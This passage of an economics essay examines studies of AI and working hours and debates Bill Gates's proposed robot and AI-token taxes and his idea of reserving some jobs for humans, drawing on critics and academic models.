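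*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), an American study, suggests the opposite. It analysed diaries in which more than 124,000 people outside the technology industry each recorded a single day between 2004 and 2023. After ChatGPT came out, working hours rose in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Moving from the least exposed quarter of occupations to the most exposed was associated with an extra 3.75 hours a week. The researchers suggest that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. Hours grew most where workers had little bargaining power or where competition forced firms to pass the gains on to customers, leaving workers too little extra income to feel they could afford time off.

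An effect of 3.75 hours is surprisingly large for one year when many people had barely tried AI. The study measures how closely an occupation's tasks resemble AI patents, not whether anyone in it used AI, so other changes in office work after the pandemic may account for part of the result. The Danish comparison of AI users and non-users is better evidence on contracted hours, but the diaries can capture unpaid evening work that payroll records leave out.

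Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, saw how such extra work can arise when they spent eight months studying a technology company with 200 employees. In the university's account of the research, Counts describes how staff with AI tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. One technology company may be unusual, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. When a task becomes quick, people start doing things they would once have left to a colleague or not done at all.

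All these data come from the technology's early years, and far more capable systems could save far more time. But freeing a whole day takes more than faster individual work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month randomised experiment in which firms across several industries gave some employees access to Copilot, an AI assistant. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31 per cent, but no less time in meetings. An employee can answer email faster alone, but dropping a meeting or closing the office on Fridays requires everyone else to agree. The companies in the four-day trial had reached that agreement before they started.

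## Taxing machines and reserving jobs for people

Rivals can undercut any single employer that protects jobs, so Gates wants governments to set rules that apply to every employer. Since 2017 he has promoted a tax on machines that do human work, and in 2026 he also proposed reserving some jobs for people. The tax would correct the American tax code's bias in favor of machines, but at the rates he has described it would probably save few jobs. Reserving jobs would protect them more directly, but it would cost more for everyone who pays for that work.

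### From a robot tax to a token tax

Early in 2017 Gates told the news site Quartz that a person who does $50,000 worth of work in a factory pays income tax and social security tax on it. If a robot takes over that work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He was willing to slow automation somewhat while governments worked out how to help the communities it hurt most. The tax revenue would pay people to care for the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs. He also thought a tax was better than "just banning some elements" of automation.

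He did not want to pay people to stay at home. In a Reddit Q&A that February, he wrote that countries would eventually be rich enough to provide a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but that even the United States could not yet afford to let people stop working.

In his August 2026 essay, Gates extended the tax to AI tokens, the small units of text or data that models process and providers bill for. He wrote that it would slow "the rush away from human labor a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. The tax would have to exempt uses such as making medicine and education cheaper. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) adds that Gates expects governments to collect less income tax just as more people need help. He wants the money to reach people whose hours or wages fall as well as those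 who lose their jobs, so a worker whose employer cuts the week to three days might recover some of the lost pay.

Gates gave a more specific version on 29 September, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026). The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should define "a unit of labor" and charge the same payroll tax on it whether a human or a robot does the work.

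### How far the tax code favours robots

Employees and employers in the United States each generally pay 7.65 per cent of wages in payroll tax, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). On a $50,000 wage, each pays $3,825, so the worker costs the employer $53,825 and keeps $46,175 before income tax. A robot that does the same work for $50,000 is cheaper for the employer, even though the person might have done the job for less than $50,000 without the tax.

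Gates also blames the rule that lets a company write off a robot straight away, but this part of his argument is weaker. Congress made full expensing permanent for most equipment in 2025, so companies can deduct a machine's whole cost in the year they buy it, much as they deduct wages when they pay them. At the 21 per cent corporate rate, spending $50,000 on either a worker or a robot lowers a company's federal tax bill by $10,500. Expensing becomes a subsidy mainly when a company borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest as well.

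Overall, US taxes still strongly favour machines over workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that taxes took between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent of the return to labour, but only about 5 per cent of the return to equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. A robot tax would narrow this gap. Lower taxes on wages would also narrow it, without requiring a definition of a robot, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

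Equal tax treatment would not save the job in Gates's example of a $20-an-hour worker and a $10-an-hour robot. With the employer's payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53 an hour. If the government taxed the robot at the full 15.3 per cent of the $20 wage it replaced, the robot would cost $13.06 an hour, and the employer would still save $8.47. A payroll-style tax would change decisions only where people and machines cost nearly the same, and such cases would become rarer as machines got cheaper.

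The tax also wouldn't raise much new money. Each $7,650 collected on a robot would replace $7,650 that a worker and an employer used to pay, and that money already funds Social Security pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. To pay for retraining as well, the government would need a higher rate, or machines would have to do more taxable work than the people they replaced.

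### The case against taxing machines

Lawrence Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, responded to Gates within weeks of the Quartz interview in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). He asked why a government should single out robots when boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking also save labour. He also doubted that officials could tell machines that replace workers from machines that help them. Powers made the same point in a Tax Policy Center post, *Would Bill Gates’s proposed robot tax help workers?*, using the example of the washing machine, which put launderers out of work but helped millions of women take paid jobs.

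Gates's "unit of labor" partly addresses this, because the tax would apply to the work rather than to a particular kind of machine. But the tax office would have to decide how many hours of human work a chatbot had done, and for a task that no person ever did, there would be no wage on which to base the tax. A simple charge on every AI bill would avoid both problems, but it would fall on the medical and educational uses that Gates wants to spare.

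Summers's main objection was that the tax would make society poorer. He imagined 50 people building robots that could do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them, and everyone would lose the extra output. He preferred to let them build the robots and then protect the displaced workers through taxes and transfers, retraining, wage subsidies and perhaps public jobs. He also warned that the tax would drive production abroad.

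Gates concedes that the tax is inefficient. He replies that his critics are "not considering the broader value of work for individuals and society", and that a fast-growing economy can absorb "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. This is reasonable if people value their jobs for more than the pay.

Robert Seamans of New York University's Stern School of Business also opposed the tax in 2017. In remarks that Pringle quotes, he said that, based on "the data we currently have", it would reduce hiring where robots complement workers. His objection would be weaker if machines came to replace workers much more often than they helped them.

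The economist David Friedman disputes the idea that a robot's work escapes tax. In *A Proposal to Triple Tax Robots*, he points out that a robot earns income for its owner. A company pays corporate tax on that income and its shareholders pay tax on their dividends, so Gates is asking for a third tax.

Friedman is right that the income is taxable, but the amounts can be small. Suppose the robot that replaces the $50,000 worker costs $40,000 a year. The company's profit rises by $13,825, and it pays $2,903 of that in corporate tax, which is less than half of the lost payroll tax. Taxes on dividends and on the robot's makers add to that revenue. But if competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers, as Gates expects, it will have little extra profit to tax.

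Fortune (2026) reported in August that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected Gates's tax on robots and tokens but was "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the ultra-wealthy more. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI became more expensive, so Huang has a financial interest in opposing the tax. But taxing wealth would fit Summers's advice to let output grow and then share it.

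### When a robot tax makes economic sense

Friedman allows that someone could construct arguments that "were not absurd" for taxing machines that replace labour. Other economists, writing independently of Gates, have done so. They start by noting that governments cannot compensate displaced workers perfectly, which weakens Summers's argument. An income tax depends on what people earn, regardless of whether a machine has lowered their wages.

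Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modelled an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. A tax on robots raises routine workers' wages relative to other workers' wages. This reduces inequality more efficiently than the income tax can, and the benefit can outweigh some lost output. In their model, the government should tax robots until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, retire. After that, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose their training with robots in mind.

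Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used evidence on how robots affect high and low wages to work out how to set such a tax. With American data, they estimated rates of only a few per cent. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising.

Both papers support a robot tax in principle, but a much more modest one than Gates seems to have in mind. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*, he says he is talking about the biggest change to the tax system in his lifetime. Both papers also assume that some workers remain hard to replace. If AI could do nearly every job, younger people could not avoid being replaced by choosing a different career, and the argument for ending the tax after one generation would be weaker.

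### Two ways to tax tokens

Others had proposed taxing tokens before Gates's essay appeared. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* names Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, a Democrat who ran for governor of California. Steyer wanted to charge large AI companies a fraction of a cent for each unit of data they process. The investor Mark Cuban suggested less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Ranbeer's *Taxing the machine*.

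These are fixed charges, so unlike a percentage of the bill, they don't shrink when prices fall. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Gates in August 2026 with *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, which uses figures from Stanford's AI Index to show how fast prices can fall. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cost $20 in November 2022 and seven cents by October 2024.

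| Price of a million tokens | Fixed tax of $0.05, as a share of the price | Revenue per million tokens from a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.25% | $2.00 |
| $0.07 | 71% | $0.007 |

A fixed charge that was trivial in 2022 would therefore have become punishing within two years. The AI Daily Brief reports this objection from a reply to Cuban, whose 50-cent charge would be about seven times the later price. Etzioni worries instead that the safety net would depend on "a number that falls every year while displacement rises". That worry applies to a percentage tax, since a fixed charge raises the same five cents whatever the price.

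Etzioni's figures overstate the revenue problem, because revenue also depends on how much people buy. Fortune (2026) reported that the effective price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 38 per cent between 1 August and early September 2026. To raise the same amount from a percentage tax, the company would have had to sell about 61 per cent more tokens. That is a large increase for a few weeks, but customers use more AI as it gets cheaper, and many move to better models that cost more. A percentage tax adjusts automatically to falling prices, whereas a legislature would have to keep cutting a fixed charge.

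Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who proposed a token-tax bill in August 2026, plans to measure both tokens and revenue from AI sales. He said this would stop companies from gaming the system, in an interview reproduced in the TaxProf Blog post *NY Times*.

None of these designs addresses Etzioni's objection that tokens measure effort rather than displacement. A school class working through calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few. According to The AI Daily Brief, the same content also takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and ten to fifteen times as many in some less common languages.

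In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three engineering researchers at Oxford, make the most detailed case for a token tax, though they were not responding to Gates. They would add the tax to the AI provider's bill as a percentage of the price of the tokens, and they suggest separate rates for different languages and families of models. To avoid discouraging investment, they would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another.

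This exemption follows standard economic advice against taxing the things firms use in production, but it means the tax would serve only one of Gates's two purposes, raising money, and would not slow job displacement. A company that replaces its call centre with AI is buying a business service, so it would pay no token tax, while someone using a chatbot at home would. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* makes the same distinction between taxing final users and taxing computing itself, and describes a tax on computing as a major departure for the American system. Slowing displacement would require taxing business use, which would cause some of the lost output that Summers warned about.

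### AI abroad and on private machines

Etzioni also thinks governments could not collect a token tax. Models now run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that would refuse to take part. An American tax would make every Chinese model look cheaper.

Charging the tax where the customer is, rather than where the server is, deals with part of this. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* proposes rates of 15 to 25 per cent, similar to value added tax, and notes that many countries already collect tax on foreign streaming services such as Netflix. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the AI providers' token counts. If a count could not be verified, the provider would pay a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The researchers acknowledge that reliable outside checks and fair standard rates do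 not exist yet.

They also have no ready answer for a company that runs a free model on its own computers, where there is no bill to tax. They suggest research into monitoring advanced chips, but that would be a large system to build just to collect a sales tax. For now the gap is small. Fortune reported that only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending company, use open-source or Chinese models. Most American businesses are evidently not choosing their AI on price alone, and a tax of a few per cent would probably not change that. A tax large enough to protect many jobs would give them a much stronger reason to switch to free models.

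### Jobs only for people

Human Reserved would forbid replacing people in some jobs, whereas a tax would make it more expensive. Gates compares the idea to a nature reserve, land that a society could build on but chooses to leave alone. He told Axios that some jobs would belong to humans "forever", and suggested childcare and jury service as things people are better suited to. In the essay he says that a robot should not tell a patient about an incurable disease, even though it could.

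Gates would protect other jobs only temporarily, for the sake of workers who cannot realistically start again. His example is a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and should not be expected to find a job in elder care fulfilling. In 2017 he had hoped to move displaced workers into that kind of job. He would now phase AI in over years or decades for such people. This resembles the robot tax of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, which ends when the affected generation retires.

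Etzioni accepts reserving work for people when its value depends on a human doing it, but not protecting jobs because the workers would struggle to find others, which he says makes the service more expensive. He also believes that reserving care for people would favour the rich, because when there are too few carers, the families who can pay most will get them. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections show about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. Etzioni would raise carers' pay and use machines for the hours nobody covers. He has a stake in this, since he sits on the board of the company behind ElliQ, an AI companion for older people, but the shortage he describes is real.

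His criticism is strongest against a complete ban, but Gates does not want one in health care or education. In those fields Gates would keep a human in charge and let that person use AI to do more. Gates also accepts that countries may choose differently. Lawyers on the Paul, Weiss podcast Waking Up With AI cited Japan, which has too few young people to care for the old and might welcome robots. Differences between countries matter little for childcare, which parents cannot import, but a country that reserved factory work for people would have to subsidise its factories or keep out cheaper foreign goods. Gates does not say who would choose the reserved jobs or how governments would catch companies that cheat.

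Gates told Axios that "a very extreme form" of this policy might reserve 40 per cent of jobs for people at first, "but that's as high as I can get". GeekWire reported that even this figure relies partly on work-sharing. If people kept 40 per cent of today's working hours and today's workers shared them equally, a five-day week would become two days. Gates has not presented the figure this way, and people would presumably also do some work outside the reserved jobs.

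Such a week would resemble the one in the 2025 headlines, but at an unchanged hourly rate, a $50,000 worker who went from five days to two would earn $20,000. If machines did the other three days' work and were subject to payroll tax on the same terms, the tax would raise $4,590 a year towards the missing $30,000, but that money would already be needed for Social Security and Medicare.
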